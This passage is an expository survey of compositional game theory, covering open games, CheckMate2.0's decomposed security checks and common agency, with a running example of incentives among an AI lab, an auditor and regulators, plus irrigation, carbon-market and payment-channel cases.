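The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The lab makes move y, the auditor produces a file, k converts the file into fines, and C_H passes the lab's share back. If the auditor checks, k′(violate) = 4 − 10 × 0.5 = −1. If the auditor skips, k′(violate) = 4 − 0 = 4. These are the lab's two contexts from before, now derived from the audit stage.

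The formula also shows that a change far from the lab can alter the lab's choice. If a legislature halves the lab's fine to 5, only k changes. With a diligent auditor, k′(violate) becomes 4 − 5 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the lab violates.

The pair (σ′, τ′) is a best response to (σ, τ) if σ′ is a best response in the context (x, k′) and τ′ is a best response in the context (P_G(σ, x), k). If the combined game follows some still earlier stage, it has a coplay function of its own:

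C(σ, τ, x, q) = C_G(σ, x, C_H(τ, P_G(σ, x), q))

A result q goes back through the audit and then through the lab.

Ghani and colleagues proved that the grouping makes no difference, apart from how the strategies are labelled. A modeller gets the same game by joining the lab to the auditor and then adding the regulator as by joining the auditor to the regulator and then adding the lab. Separate teams can therefore model separate levels, as long as they agree on what passes between the levels.

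### What the theorems prove

Two theorems connect open games to ordinary game theory. If single decisions are placed side by side, then for any payoffs the equilibria of the composite are exactly the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game in which everyone moves at once. If the decisions form a chain in which each player sees all earlier moves, the composite has the same best responses and Nash equilibria as the ordinary sequential game. Both theorems concern non-random strategies and assume that each decision belongs to a different player.

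The theorems show that building a game from its parts correctly computes the incentives of the whole, but they don't imply that a well-behaved lab will stay well behaved when it is joined to other components. Ghani, Kupke and colleagues (2017), in *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games*, answer "Clearly not" to the question of whether an optimal strategy for one game must be part of an optimal strategy for a larger game that contains it.

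The theorems also don't determine which equilibrium will occur. Suppose two regulators want to use the same reporting format and don't care which of two formats it is. Agreement on either one is an equilibrium. Ten unrelated pairs of such regulators together have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equilibria, even though each pair is trivial to analyse.

### Irrigation in Nepal

Frey and colleagues built their irrigation models with software for open games written in the programming language Haskell. The user proposes a strategy for each player, and the program lists every decision that a player would rather change, along with the payoff from the best alternative. An empty list means that the proposal is an equilibrium. Finding equilibria takes more work than checking them. For one version with five two-way decisions, the researchers had the program test all 32 combinations. With 30 such decisions there would be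 about a billion. (CheckMate2.0, a tool for verifying the strategic properties of protocols, automates a related task.)

The basic component in these models is one farmer's plot. Its input is the water level and its output is a lower level, so three plots in sequence make a canal. The canal starts with 10 units of water. Opening the gate slightly takes 2 units, and flooding the field takes 5 if that much is left.

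Without a monitor, one equilibrium is for all three farmers to flood. In another, the first two flood and the third shows restraint. The first two have already used all the water, so the third farmer's choice makes no difference. Someone who saw only the third farmer's gate might mistake this for cooperation.

In the version with a paid monitor, the monitor's decision becomes an extra input to every plot. The monitor earns 20% of the water each farmer takes, and working costs 1. If three farmers each take 2 units, an honest monitor earns 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. A monitor who shirks earns nothing, so working is slightly better. With two farmers, the monitor would earn only 0.8 before the cost of working, and so would shirk. A result showing that the monitor works honestly on a canal with three farmers therefore doesn't carry over to a canal with two.

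Some Nepali communities have the farmers take turns as monitor. In the model, a random draw gives the job to one of four farmers. The monitor's reward for honest work is access to a field at the end of the canal, which gets enough water only if everyone upstream complies. The program confirmed that the researchers' proposed strategies form an equilibrium.

They also tried giving the job permanently to one farmer, and the result depended on that farmer's position. In one version the job costs nothing and pays nothing. Suppose the monitor shirks, the first two farmers flood and the last two get no water. If the last farmer is the monitor, this is not an equilibrium, because that farmer could raise their own harvest from 0 to 2 by working. If the first farmer is the monitor, it is an equilibrium, because the monitor is one of the farmers flooding.

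With the first farmer as monitor, the program also accepts the opposite outcome, in which the monitor works and all four farmers hold back. This result is weaker than it looks because the program tests each decision separately. The first farmer gets 2 by working honestly and opening the gate slightly. Shirking alone still brings 2 and flooding alone brings a penalty, so neither change helps the farmer, but the program doesn't test doing both, which would bring 5.

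The same problem could arise in any model where one party acts in two components, such as a company that both develops an AI system and evaluates it. The composition rules treat the two decisions as if different players made them. To catch this kind of deviation, a modeller has to put both decisions into one component, so that a single strategy covers them.

### A four-stage carbon market

Frey and colleagues' other large example is a market in permits to emit carbon dioxide. It has four stages in sequence: an initial allocation of permits, a round of production, a resale market and another round of production. Both rounds of production use the same component, so the modellers have to write it only once.

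Production alone involves no strategy, because a firm can decide how much to make without thinking about its rivals. It becomes strategic when it sits between the allocation and the resale market. Suppose a firm can earn 5 by using a permit. If production is the only stage, the firm does best to use the permit. If the firm expects to resell the permit for 7, it does better to keep it, and the resale price depends on how many permits the other firms have used. The production component is the same in both cases and only k differs, as with the lab and the two kinds of auditor.

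Frey and colleagues note that existing models often cover only one or two stages, so they don't show how the whole process works. For example, how permits are allocated in the first stage can affect the resale market two stages later. Their own model covers the whole process, but they didn't solve it, so it doesn't yet show which allocation rule works best.

### Random choices, hidden information and repetition

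The circular audit example, in which the regulator reviewed an audit only after a violation came to light, has no equilibrium in fixed choices. The original theory can show this, but it can't find the equilibrium in which both sides randomise. *Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* (Ghani, Kupke and colleagues, 2020) extends the theory to do so. It keeps the moves and payoffs and changes only the equilibrium condition, which now applies to probability distributions over strategies. If the auditor checks with probability a, the lab's context becomes k(comply) = 0 and k(violate) = 4 − 5a, the same expected payoffs that gave the mixed equilibrium earlier.

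The extension requires players in different components to randomise independently. It doesn't yet cover correlated equilibria, in which players act on a shared signal. For example, it wouldn't cover two inspectorates that used one lottery to decide which of them visits a lab each month.

Carbon producers don't know how much their rivals value permits, and the original theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty. *Bayesian open games* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2019) introduced a way to represent it. *The Category of Node-and-Choice Extensive-Form Games* (2020) notes that their theory covers games of finite length, and that an ordinary game with hidden information becomes an open game together with a context.

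The rule for sequences also allows empty threats, because it tests a later player only in the situation that the earlier player's strategy brings about. Ghani, Kupke and colleagues (2020) use a game in which two firms decide in turn whether to enter a market. If both enter, each loses 10. If only one enters, it gains 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the second firm plans to enter whatever happens, so the first stays out. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the first firm would lose 10 by entering and the second is getting its best possible payoff. But if the first firm did enter, the second would rather stay out and get 0 than carry out its threat and lose 10.

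Oversight relies heavily on such threats. In the model, a regulator's threat to shut down a lab may keep the lab compliant even if the regulator would never carry it out, because no violation ever occurs to test the threat. Ghani and colleagues (2017) address this by requiring each later strategy to be a best response after every possible earlier move, including moves nobody is expected to make. Economists call this requirement subgame perfection. In the market example, it leaves only the equilibrium in which the first firm enters and the second stays out.

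The same work covers games that repeat forever. It defines such a game as one round followed by another copy of the same endless game, with strategies that can depend on what happened in earlier rounds. The construction is limited to games with no starting observation and a coplay function that passes payoffs back unchanged. The irrigation model would need a more general construction, because each farmer's options depend on the water level.

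### Work from 2025 and 2026

Real payoffs are never known exactly. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, counts a choice as approximately optimal, within ε, if it is exactly optimal for some payoffs that differ from the real ones by at most ε at each move. With a diligent auditor, the lab gets 0 for complying and −1 for violating. If each estimate is off by less than 0.5, the errors cannot close this gap of 1, so complying is the lab's only approximately optimal choice.

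Ghani proved that when components with finitely many moves are placed side by side, the approximate equilibria of the whole are exactly the combinations of approximate equilibria of the parts, with the same ε. Replacing each part with one within ε of it also keeps the whole within ε of the original.

Sequences are harder. An approximate equilibrium of a sequence splits into approximate equilibria of its stages if the coplay functions don't magnify differences. An audit stage that subtracts a fine meets this condition, but a stage that tripled every fine on its way back to the lab would turn an error of 0.5 into an error of 1.5. Ghani thinks the reverse, that approximate equilibria of the stages combine into one for the sequence, is unlikely to be provable. Ghani also states, without including the proof, that replacing a stage in a sequence changes the whole by a bounded amount.

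*Game Petri Nets* (Zhu, 2026) instead joins games using a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens sit in places and a step can happen only when the right tokens are present. Some of the places have games attached, and the outcomes of these games produce tokens that start or block later games. When only one game is active at a time, a set of steady strategies is an equilibrium of the whole exactly when it is an equilibrium of each local game after adding the value of what comes next to the local payoffs. These added values play the same role as k′ in an open game.

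Decomposition saves work because the computation grows with the sum of the local games' sizes rather than their product. Zhu cites a study of a 39-segment company network in which a decomposed model needed about 10⁴ nodes, while a single game tree would have needed roughly 10²⁵.

Zhu objects that open games have no built-in way to represent shared resources or to work out which situations the players can reach. Petri nets can do both, which leads to a distinction between guards and incentives. A guard is a condition that must hold before a step can happen. If a model's release requires a signed audit report, no strategy leads to a release without one, however much the lab would gain. A fine for releasing without a report only makes that release less attractive. Zhu proves that guards can certify that an outcome is unreachable, whereas incentives can change only how much the players value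 it. The guard doesn't ensure that the signed report is honest, so the auditor still needs an incentive to report honestly.

### What the theory delivers

Avarikioti and colleagues took inspiration from open games in their work on blockchains, and they show how to translate one of their games into an open game. They still complain that the theory offers "few concrete results on how strategic behaviour composes".

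Frey and colleagues would concede much of this. They call compositional game theory a "representational advance" and don't claim to offer new equilibria or faster ways to find known ones. They also accept that a large system may have dozens or hundreds of solutions, and that ordinary game theory could in principle describe everything they describe.

Their case rests on convenience. The irrigation game without a monitor fits in a payoff table with 8 outcomes. Adding a monitor doubles this to 16, and changing the cost of monitoring then means editing 8 of them. In the open-game version, the same change is a small adjustment. Tan applied the same approach to the clauses of a sales contract, which combine into nearly a million possible contracts. The models make it possible to compare how strongly different contracts favour the seller or the buyer, which few people would attempt with payoff tables.

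Avarikioti and colleagues get more definite results by studying a narrower class of systems. In one of their examples, Alice pays Dave through two intermediaries, Bob and Charlie. Each link releases its money when someone reveals a secret that at first only Dave knows. Suppose Bob owes Charlie 101 and Charlie owes Dave 100, so that Charlie earns a fee of 1. If Bob and Dave collude, Dave can give the secret straight to Bob, who uses it to collect from Alice. Charlie thinks the payment failed and earns nothing, while Bob and Dave keep the fee. Avarikioti and colleagues prove that this deviation is profitable whenever Bob owes Charlie more than Charlie owes Dave, which is normally the case because the difference is Charlie's fee.

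Open games could also represent this attack if the modeller treated Bob and Dave as one player. The composition rules would then give the right answer for any particular amounts, but finding the general condition requires studying how these payments work.

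## Stages in sequence: what each stage must report for the whole to be judged

An open game records a component's best choices in every possible context, which is far more than one overseer could put in a certificate for another. Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues (2025) proved in *Divide and Conquer* that much less is enough when players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. They divide a game into parts, analyse each separately and pass a short summary to the level above. Their program, CheckMate2.0, uses this method to check the incentives in blockchain protocols.

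A part here means a position in the game plus everything that can still happen after it. In a chain of lab, auditor and regulator, the regulator's decision is a part, and so are the auditor's and regulator's decisions together. The auditor's decision alone is not a part, because the regulator still acts after it. Each possible ending of a part fixes every player's final payoff, so the analysis begins with the last stage and works backwards.

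### Three security properties

The game is a tree. At each node one player picks a branch, and each end point gives every player a payoff. The analyst marks one path through the tree as the intended behaviour.

*Automated Security Analysis of Blockchain Protocols* (Rain, 2025) allows for players who follow the rules, players who maximise their own payoff, and "Byzantine" players, who behave arbitrarily and may want only to damage trust in the system. A game counts as secure if it has three properties.

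Weak immunity means that players who follow the rules can avoid a negative payoff, whatever the others do. A weaker version ignores losses too small to count as money, such as a short delay.

Collusion resilience means that no group can raise its total payoff above what it gets on the intended path, provided the players outside the group respond in the right way. Because the definition adds up the members' payoffs, it covers groups whose members compensate one another, for example with a bribe. It doesn't cover the group of all players.

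Practicality means that following the intended path is rational at every step, given that everyone will also act rationally later. This is subgame perfection, the condition that ruled out empty threats in the earlier market game.

### Why a yes-or-no verdict misleads

Bocevska and colleagues use a different market game to explain the difficulty. A new company decides whether to enter a market in which an established company earns 10. If the newcomer stays out, it gets 0 and the established company keeps the 10. If it enters, the established company can share the market, so that each earns 5, or start a price war, in which each loses 2. (The original uses letters instead of numbers.)

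Suppose the rules require the newcomer to stay out. The part of the game that begins after it enters isn't immune, because the newcomer would lose 2 in a price war and could do nothing to prevent one. The whole game is still immune, because a newcomer that follows the rules stays out and loses nothing, and the established company can avoid a loss by sharing. An analyst who replaced the part with the label "not immune" would wrongly conclude that the whole game isn't immune, because the label omits who is at risk.

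With practicality, the error goes the other way. Once the newcomer has entered, the established company does best by sharing the market. The intended path doesn't run through this part of the game, so that choice conflicts with nothing and the part passes, as does every other part off the intended path. But a newcomer that expects to share the market gets 5 by entering and 0 by staying out, so the whole game fails.

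Bocevska and colleagues came across all four combinations of secure and insecure parts and wholes in their experiments. The market game is enough to produce one of each:

| Intended behaviour | Property | Part after entry | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | Weak immunity | Fails | Holds |
| Stay out | Practicality | Holds | Fails |
| Stay out | Collusion resilience | Holds | Holds |
| Enter and share | Weak immunity | Fails | Fails |

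If a part of the game on the intended path lacks a property, the whole game lacks it too. Players who follow the rules will reach that part, so nothing elsewhere in the tree can make up for the failure.

The table also shows a weakness in the definitions. When the newcomer is supposed to stay out, immunity holds because the established company can respond to entry by sharing, while collusion resilience holds because it can respond with a price war. Bocevska and colleagues allow a different response for each property, reasoning that players can choose one to suit the attack they face. But here both responses are to the same move, so the established company can't both protect itself from a loss and deny the newcomer a profit.

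### What a part has to report

The main theorem lists the only information about a part that the analysis of the whole game needs:

- for weak immunity, the players for whom the part is safe
- for collusion resilience, the groups against which the part is resilient
- for practicality, every combination of payoffs that rational play in the part can produce (or, if the part is on the intended path, just whether the intended continuation is rational).

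The theorem is exact in both directions. An analysis that uses these summaries never approves an insecure game and never rejects a secure one.

The list of groups can become long. Three players form 6 groups that leave somebody out, while ten players form 1,022.

For immunity and collusion resilience, each node follows one of four rules:

| Position in the tree | Safe for player P if | Resilient against group S if |
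|---|---|---|
| End of the game | P's payoff is at least 0 | S's total is no more than on the intended path |
| A possible opponent moves (anyone but P, or a member of S) | Every branch is safe for P | Every branch is resilient against S |
| P, or someone outside S, moves on the intended path | The intended branch is safe for P | The intended branch is resilient against S |
| P, or someone outside S, moves elsewhere | At least one branch is safe for P | At least one branch is resilient against S |

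An opponent might take any branch, so every branch has to pass. A player who follows the rules has no choice on the intended path, but elsewhere they can pick the branch that gives the best protection.

Checking practicality requires the actual payoffs, because a player who moves earlier has to compare them. The end of the game has only one combination of payoffs to report. At a node off the intended path, the report includes a combination if rational play can reach it through one branch and every other branch has at least one rational outcome that is no better than it for that node's player. At a node on the intended path, the intended branch has to pass, and every other branch needs at least one rational outcome that is no better than the intended payoff for that node's player.

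A part may have several rational outcomes because a player may be indifferent between two moves. Players who moved earlier may care a great deal which move that player picks.

### Certificates for a lab, an auditor and a regulator

The running example needs some changes to fit into such a tree. Suppose an audit reveals every violation, and the auditor's fee leaves it with 2 after the cost of the check. Without a fee, an honest auditor would lose 1 and the game would fail immunity. Reporting a violation takes extra work, which reduces the auditor's payoff by 1. If the auditor conceals a violation, the regulator finds out and can fine both the lab and the auditor 10 or do nothing. Imposing the fines brings the regulator a net benefit of 1, perhaps in public credit. The intended path is for the lab to comply.

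| Course of events | Lab | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab complies | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Lab violates, auditor reports | −6 | 1 | 0 |
| Lab violates, auditor conceals, regulator acts | −6 | −8 | 1 |
| Lab violates, auditor conceals, regulator ignores | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The last stage is the regulator's decision after a concealed violation. It is unsafe for the lab and the auditor, since the regulator may fine them, but the regulator can avoid a loss. The stage is not resilient against the regulator alone, which gets 1 by acting and 0 on the intended path. It is also not resilient against the lab and regulator together, who get 4 if the regulator ignores the violation. The only rational outcome is for the regulator to act.

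One level up, the auditor decides whether to report. Applying the rules gives these two summaries:

| | Regulator's stage | Auditor's and regulator's stages together |
|---|---|---|
| Safe for | Regulator | Auditor and regulator |
| Not resilient against | Regulator alone; lab with regulator | No group |
| Rational payoffs (lab, auditor, regulator) | (−6, −8, 1) | (−6, 1, 0) |

The auditor can protect itself by reporting. Reporting also stops the lab and regulator from profiting together, because the case never reaches the stage where the regulator could ignore it. At the top, the lab gets 0 if it complies and an expected −6 if it violates. The whole game has all three properties, although a simple verdict on the regulator's stage would have been "insecure".

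Now suppose that acting lowers the regulator's payoff by 1 instead of raising it. The rational outcome of the last stage becomes (4, 2, 0), because the regulator ignores the violation. The auditor then conceals the violation, because it gets 2 by concealing and 1 by reporting. The lab gains 4 by violating, and practicality fails. The whole game still has the other two properties, but its resilience against the lab and auditor now depends on a regulator willing to act even though this lowers its payoff, which a certificate covering only collusion would not show.

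If the regulator neither gains nor loses by acting, both of its choices are rational and the certificate has to list both outcomes. The whole game then passes because in one rational course of events the regulator acts and the lab is fined, even though nothing makes the regulator choose that course. The rules count a tie in favour of the intended path, so anyone who relies on a certificate should check whether the verdict depends on a tie.

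A certificate must also include the intended payoffs it used. Suppose the government starts paying labs 5 for complying. No payoff in the regulator's stage changes, but the lab and regulator together now get 5 on the intended path and only 4 from an ignored violation, so the stage becomes resilient against them. Its old certificate is out of date because of a change in a part of the tree it doesn't cover.

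The choice of players matters even more. Together, the lab, auditor and regulator get 6 from a violation they all overlook and 2 from compliance. The game still counts as collusion resilient because these three are the only players, and Bocevska and colleagues exclude groups that contain every player, on the grounds that nobody is left to be harmed. They suggest checking such groups as a possible extension. In oversight, the people harmed are often outside the process. If the modeller adds the public as a fourth player that makes no moves and loses 5 from any violation, the original three no longer include every player, and the game is no longer collusion resilient. It also fails immunity, because the public can't stop a lab that is willing to violate even at a loss to itself.

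### Payoffs left as letters

A fine or a fee may not be known in advance, so CheckMate2.0 lets the user enter letters in place of numbers, with conditions such as p > 0. At each comparison it calls a solver, a program that determines whether an inequality holds for all the permitted values. If the inequality holds for some values and not for others, CheckMate2.0 analyses the two cases separately.

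Bocevska and colleagues try this on the market game by dropping the assumption that a price war is costly. The program must then cover the case where both companies profit from a price war. In that case the newcomer gains by entering, so the game is no longer collusion resilient. When a property fails, the program can also compute the weakest extra condition that would restore it.

In the lab example, let r be what the regulator gains by acting and F the lab's fine. Practicality then holds exactly when r ≥ 0 and F ≥ 4. The auditor's fine isn't part of the condition because a regulator that acts on concealed violations fines the lab anyway, so the lab has the same reason to comply whether or not the auditor reports. If r is negative, no fine on the lab is large enough, because the auditor conceals the violation and the lab never pays.

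### How much time splitting saves

The earlier version of the program, described in *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (2024), turned a whole game into a theorem-proving task in real arithmetic. Bocevska and colleagues compared the two versions on 15 games, including models of Bitcoin's Lightning network, which handles payments outside the blockchain. These are some of the times in seconds:

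| Game | Nodes | Property | CheckMate2.0 | CheckMate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 549,946 | Weak immunity | 5.3 | 255 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 549,946 | Collusion resilience | 5.3 | 287 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 549,946 | Practicality | 37 | Unfinished after 8 hours |
| Lightning payment, 3 parties | 21,688 | Practicality | 33 | 35 |
| Closing a Lightning channel | 221 | Practicality | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Pirate game | 79 | Collusion resilience | 0.041 | 0.029 |

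The weaker form of immunity also took about 5 seconds for tic-tac-toe, compared with 256 for the old version. CheckMate2.0 visited only about 18,000 of the nodes for these three properties, because the rules often let it stop after one suitable branch. It had to visit every node to check practicality.

Splitting doesn't always help. In one version of the channel-closing game, the new program made 38,220 small calls to the solver instead of the old program's single large one, and took about six times as long. Bocevska and colleagues attribute this to a poor choice of cases. The pirate game is tiny, but its four players can form 14 possible groups, which leads to many trivial checks.

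The largest test was a Lightning payment among four parties, whose tree had 144,342,306 nodes. The full tree didn't fit into the 200 gigabytes of disk space the researchers had set aside, so they generated 1,440 subtrees for the final phase of the payment, solved each as they went and kept only the results. This left a tree with 396 ordinary nodes and 1,440 solved ones, which took up about 60 megabytes.

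The payment protocol passed only the weaker form of immunity. It failed full immunity, collusion resilience and practicality. The collusion failure is unsurprising, since Bob and Dave steal Charlie's fee in this kind of four-party payment.

Splitting can also save work when a protocol changes, since only the changed part and the nodes above it need a new analysis. It can save work when parts repeat, too. Bocevska (2025) points out in her thesis, *Extending Game-Theoretic Security of Blockchain Protocols with Compositional Reasoning and Conditional Actions*, that a model of channel closing contains eight subtrees with the same structure, and that an identical subtree needs solving only once.

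### What the trees leave out

The theorems cover finite games without chance moves in which every player knows everything that has happened. The original running example breaks two of these conditions, because the regulator picks audits at random and in secret. A modeller could replace the random audits with an expected fine, but immunity would then mean only that honest players don't lose on average, and an unlucky one could still lose heavily.

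Hidden information is a deeper problem, because an auditor who doesn't know whether the lab has broken the rules has to make the same choice in both cases. The two cases can't be analysed separately, since the best choice depends on how likely each one is. The method therefore doesn't cover the circular audit example, in which the lab and auditor both randomised. By contrast, a finite game where players see every move always has some rational course of play without randomising.

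Bocevska's thesis relaxes the framework differently, by adding outside conditions that no player controls, such as exchange rates. In her version of the market game, the newcomer is supposed to stay out if the potential profit is less than ten times the entry fee, and to enter otherwise. The intended behaviour is then itself a tree, with a branch for each condition.

Bocevska defines two versions of each property. The strong version requires the property to hold under all consistent conditions. The weak version requires it to hold only under some favourable set of conditions, which may differ from one player to the next. She argues that the strong version can be too strict when some conditions are extremely unlikely. But she assigns no probabilities to the conditions, so the weak version may be met only in a very unlikely case. Her test games had at most 97 nodes, and each check took less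 than a second.

Even a correct analysis depends on how well the game it is given represents the protocol. Rain criticises an earlier model of the Lightning network that left out fees and considered only honest ways of closing a channel. No analysis of that model could have found the theft of Charlie's fee, because the model had no fees. Bocevska and colleagues used a script to generate their three-party payment model, which was too large to write by hand, and they leave deriving models from a protocol's source code to future work.

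A model can also miss a failure by leaving out a possible order of events. In an example from Bocevska and colleagues, a bank adds up a customer's two accounts while another procedure moves money between them. Suppose the current account holds 100, the savings account is empty and the transfer is 20. If the bank reads the current account before the transfer and the savings account after it, the total is 120. If it reads both while the money is in transit, the total is 80. Each procedure is correct alone, and the error appears only in a model that lets their steps mix.

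For the same reason, somebody has to put all the connected procedures into one tree before the method can divide it. Avarikioti and colleagues list the original CheckMate among the tools that examine protocols in isolation. CheckMate2.0 can split a large game, but it doesn't detect that two separately written games share a player. If an auditor works for two regulators and each regulator models only its own dealings with the auditor, both trees can pass while the auditor profits by playing one regulator off against the other.

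## Several overseers acting on one lab

A lab that answers to several regulators may be able to play them off against each other, as may an auditor who works for two. This problem arises even when every regulator's rules are fixed, and it gets worse when the regulators choose their rules with each other in mind.

### Promising the same staff twice

In the earlier licence example, a bidder who values one licence at 10 and a second at nothing loses money by bidding honestly in two auctions at once. If the best rival bids are 6 and 7, the bidder loses 3 by bidding 10 in both auctions but gains 4 by bidding 10 in only the first.

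Knowing this doesn't help much, because the bids are sealed. Suppose that the best rival bid in each auction is 6 with probability p and 14 otherwise. A bidder who enters one auction gains 4p on average. One who enters both gains 4 by winning exactly one licence and loses 2 by winning both, which comes to

4 × 2p(1 − p) − 2p² = 8p − 10p².

Entering both is better than entering one if p is below 0.4, and worse if p is above 0.4. The bidder therefore has to guess how the rivals will bid, which a strategy-proof auction is meant to make unnecessary.

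Suppose a lab's safety staff can complete 10 reviews a year. A regulator asks how many reviews the lab can handle and assigns that number. The lab earns a credit worth 1 for each completed review and pays a fine of 2 for each missed one. The lab does best by honestly answering 10, which earns it 10, because a lower answer would give up credits and a higher one would bring fines.

If a second regulator adopts the same rule and the lab tells both that it can do 10 reviews, it receives 20. It earns 10 for the reviews it completes and loses 20 for the 10 it misses, for a total of −10. The lab would do better if its two answers added up to 10, but then it has to understate its capacity to at least one regulator. If the second regulator raises its credit to 1.5 per completed review, the lab promises it all 10 reviews and tells the first regulator that it can't do any, even if the first regulator's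 reviews matter more for safety.

### When separate rules can be joined safely

In both examples, what a participant wants from one mechanism depends on what happens in the other. Preferences without this dependence are separable. *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models* (Chatterji and Zeng, 2023) defines separability for decisions that cover several issues, each with finitely many options. Every participant ranks the possible packages, each made up of one option per issue, without ties. The ranking is separable if the participant also has a ranking of the options on each issue and, when two packages differ on only one issue, always prefers the package with the higher-ranked option. For example, if a lab with separable preferences prefers auditor X to auditor Y under monthly reporting, it also prefers X under quarterly reporting.

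If all preferences are separable and a strategy-proof rule settles each issue using only the participants' rankings for that issue, the combined rule is also strategy-proof. When a lab lies on several issues, telling the truth would have given it an option it likes at least as much on each one. Because its preferences are separable, switching to these options one issue at a time never makes the lab worse off. The lab therefore does at least as well by telling the truth on every issue.

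Le Breton and Sen (1999) proved a converse in *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability*. If preferences are strict and separable, and the range of possible preferences is rich enough, every strategy-proof rule is decomposable into a separate rule for each issue. In that setting, separate regulators could reproduce any strategy-proof rule that a merged regulator could use.

Full separability is a strong requirement, and Chatterji and Zeng worked out how far it can be relaxed. When a participant's ranking on one issue depends on the others, Chatterji and Zeng use the ranking that results from fixing the other issues at their values in the participant's favourite package. They consider only unanimous rules, which choose any package that everyone ranks first. They call a range of preferences decomposable if such a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it splits into strategy-proof,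 unanimous rules for the separate issues. They prove that a rich range is decomposable if and only if it is "multidimensional hybrid".

In a multidimensional hybrid range, the options on each issue lie along a line with two marked points, which may coincide. When packages a and b differ on one issue only, a participant must prefer a in two cases:

- a has the option from the participant's favourite package on that issue
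- a's option lies strictly between the favourite option and b's, but not strictly between the marked points.

Chatterji and Zeng illustrate this with a town planner choosing railway stations as sites for public facilities. People in the countryside prefer sites closer to them along the line. A metro links all the stations in the city, so people who live there may rank the city sites in any order.

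The range must also include enough different rankings on each issue. Two options are neighbours if two possible rankings place them first and second in opposite orders and are otherwise identical. Chains of neighbours must connect all the options. If the two marked points differ, every option between them, including the points themselves, must have at least two neighbours within that stretch.

Richness has four parts:

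- Every package is first in some possible ranking.
- Two of the possible rankings are separable and exact opposites.
- Small changes can turn any ranking into any other with the same favourite, without changing the favourite along the way.
- For rankings with different favourites, and for any pair of packages, some series of small changes leads from one ranking to the other and reverses that pair at most once. If the favourites differ on one issue only, some series changes the favourite on that issue only.

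A small change swaps two adjacent packages in the ranking. If the ranking is separable both before and after the change, it may instead swap two options on one issue wherever they occur, provided the affected packages are adjacent.

The most useful part of the theorem for oversight is probably the first case in the definition of hybrid preferences, which requires a participant's favourite option on each issue to stay the same whatever the outcome on the others. The lab with shared staff doesn't meet this requirement, because it wants 10 reviews from one regulator if the other assigns none, and none if the other assigns 10.

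These theorems exclude payments. If payments are possible and values add up across issues, combining strategy-proof rules for separate issues still gives a strategy-proof rule, but a strategy-proof rule for the whole package may not split into separate rules for each issue. Mishra, Nath and Roy (2017), in *Separability and decomposition in mechanism design with transfers*, give an example with two issues, each with options a, b and c. A planner picks the package with the highest total value to the participants after adding a bonus of 1 to the package (b, b) and 0.95 to (a, a). If all the participants' values are close to zero, the planner picks (b, b). If one participant's value for option a on the second issue rises to 0.1, the package (a, a) scores about 1.05 and wins. This changes the decision on the first issue from b to a, even though nobody's values for that issue have changed. With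 suitable payments, each participant still does best by reporting honestly.

Unanimity rules out such bonuses because it requires the planner to choose (c, c) whenever everyone values it most, even by a small margin. Mishra and colleagues prove that, with at least three options on each issue, a unanimous strategy-proof rule must, on each issue, give each participant a fixed weight and choose the option with the highest weighted value. Apart from how it breaks ties, such a rule is decomposable. A merged regulator that uses payments can therefore make choices that separate regulators can't, such as favouring an auditor and a reporting schedule that work well together, but only if it sometimes overrides a package that everyone prefers.

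### Protocols that stay secure together

Avarikioti and colleagues prove a related theorem about blockchain protocols. Their version of incentive compatibility is stricter, because it also requires that no group gains by departing from the intended behaviour together. (A group may include at most one of the parties who process transactions.) They let the parameters of one protocol depend on what people do in another. If s is everyone's behaviour in the first protocol and s′ their behaviour in the second, a person who takes part in both has the payoff

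u₁(s) + u₂(s′; g(s)),

where g(s) is the parameter that the first protocol passes to the second. Two incentive-compatible protocols remain incentive compatible together if payoffs add up in this way and g is constant, so that nothing anyone does in the first protocol alters the second. The reason is simple: a deviation can then affect the two terms only separately, and it can't raise either of them.

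The lab with shared staff breaks the first condition because its payoffs aren't additive. Regulators who share information can break the second. Suppose a lab finds a fault in its system. Reporting it to regulator A costs the lab 1. Hiding it carries a 20% risk of a fine of 10, an expected cost of 2, so the lab reports. Regulator B charges the lab 3 for any fault it learns of. If A starts telling B about every fault it learns of, reporting costs 1 + 3 = 4, while hiding costs 0.2 × (10 + 3) = 2.6. The lab now hides the fault. To restore honest reporting without B's help, A would have to raise its fine from 10 to more than 17.

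Linked payment channels break the same condition. An example is the earlier chain of payments from Alice to Dave, released by Dave's secret, but with one intermediary and 100 at stake. Each claim has a deadline, after which the payer can take the money back. The parameter of Alice's channel is the time at which the intermediary learns the secret. If the two channels were independent, that time would be fixed and g would be constant, but in the chain Dave chooses it. If both deadlines fall on day 10 and Dave waits until the last moment, the intermediary pays Dave but has no time to collect from Alice. If Alice and Dave are working together, they keep the 100.

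The usual solution is to give Alice's channel a later deadline. Avarikioti and colleagues derive a minimum gap between the deadlines, which also allows for the time during which Alice could bribe transaction processors to hold back the intermediary's claim. Their condition is necessary, but they don't prove it sufficient. Even a single channel isn't incentive compatible by their definition, because the payer can profit from such delays near the deadline. The theorem therefore doesn't cover today's channels directly, though it would cover two unconnected channels if the designers changed the intended behaviour to account for these delays.

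### When overseers choose their own rules

So far, the regulators' rules have been fixed. In common agency, several parties, called principals, each choose incentives for the same agent. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies what happens when the principals choose at the same time, without cooperating, and can observe only the result of what the agent does. One of its examples is a firm that answers to several levels of government, each with its own aims.

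In a small example of the model, two agencies each pay a lab an amount that depends on whether it has an accident that year. The lab avoids an accident with probability 0.75 if it takes high care and 0.25 if it takes low care. A payment of w gives the lab a benefit of √w, so it dislikes risk. High care reduces the lab's benefit by 1, and it could get a benefit of 1.5 elsewhere.

The cheapest way to get low care is a flat payment of 2.25, since √2.25 = 1.5. The cheapest way to get high care is to pay 9 if there is no accident and 1 if there is one:

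- High care gives the lab 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 − 1 = 1.5.
- Low care gives it 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5.

The lab is then willing to take high care, and the expected payment is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7. High care therefore costs the agencies 4.75 more than low care.

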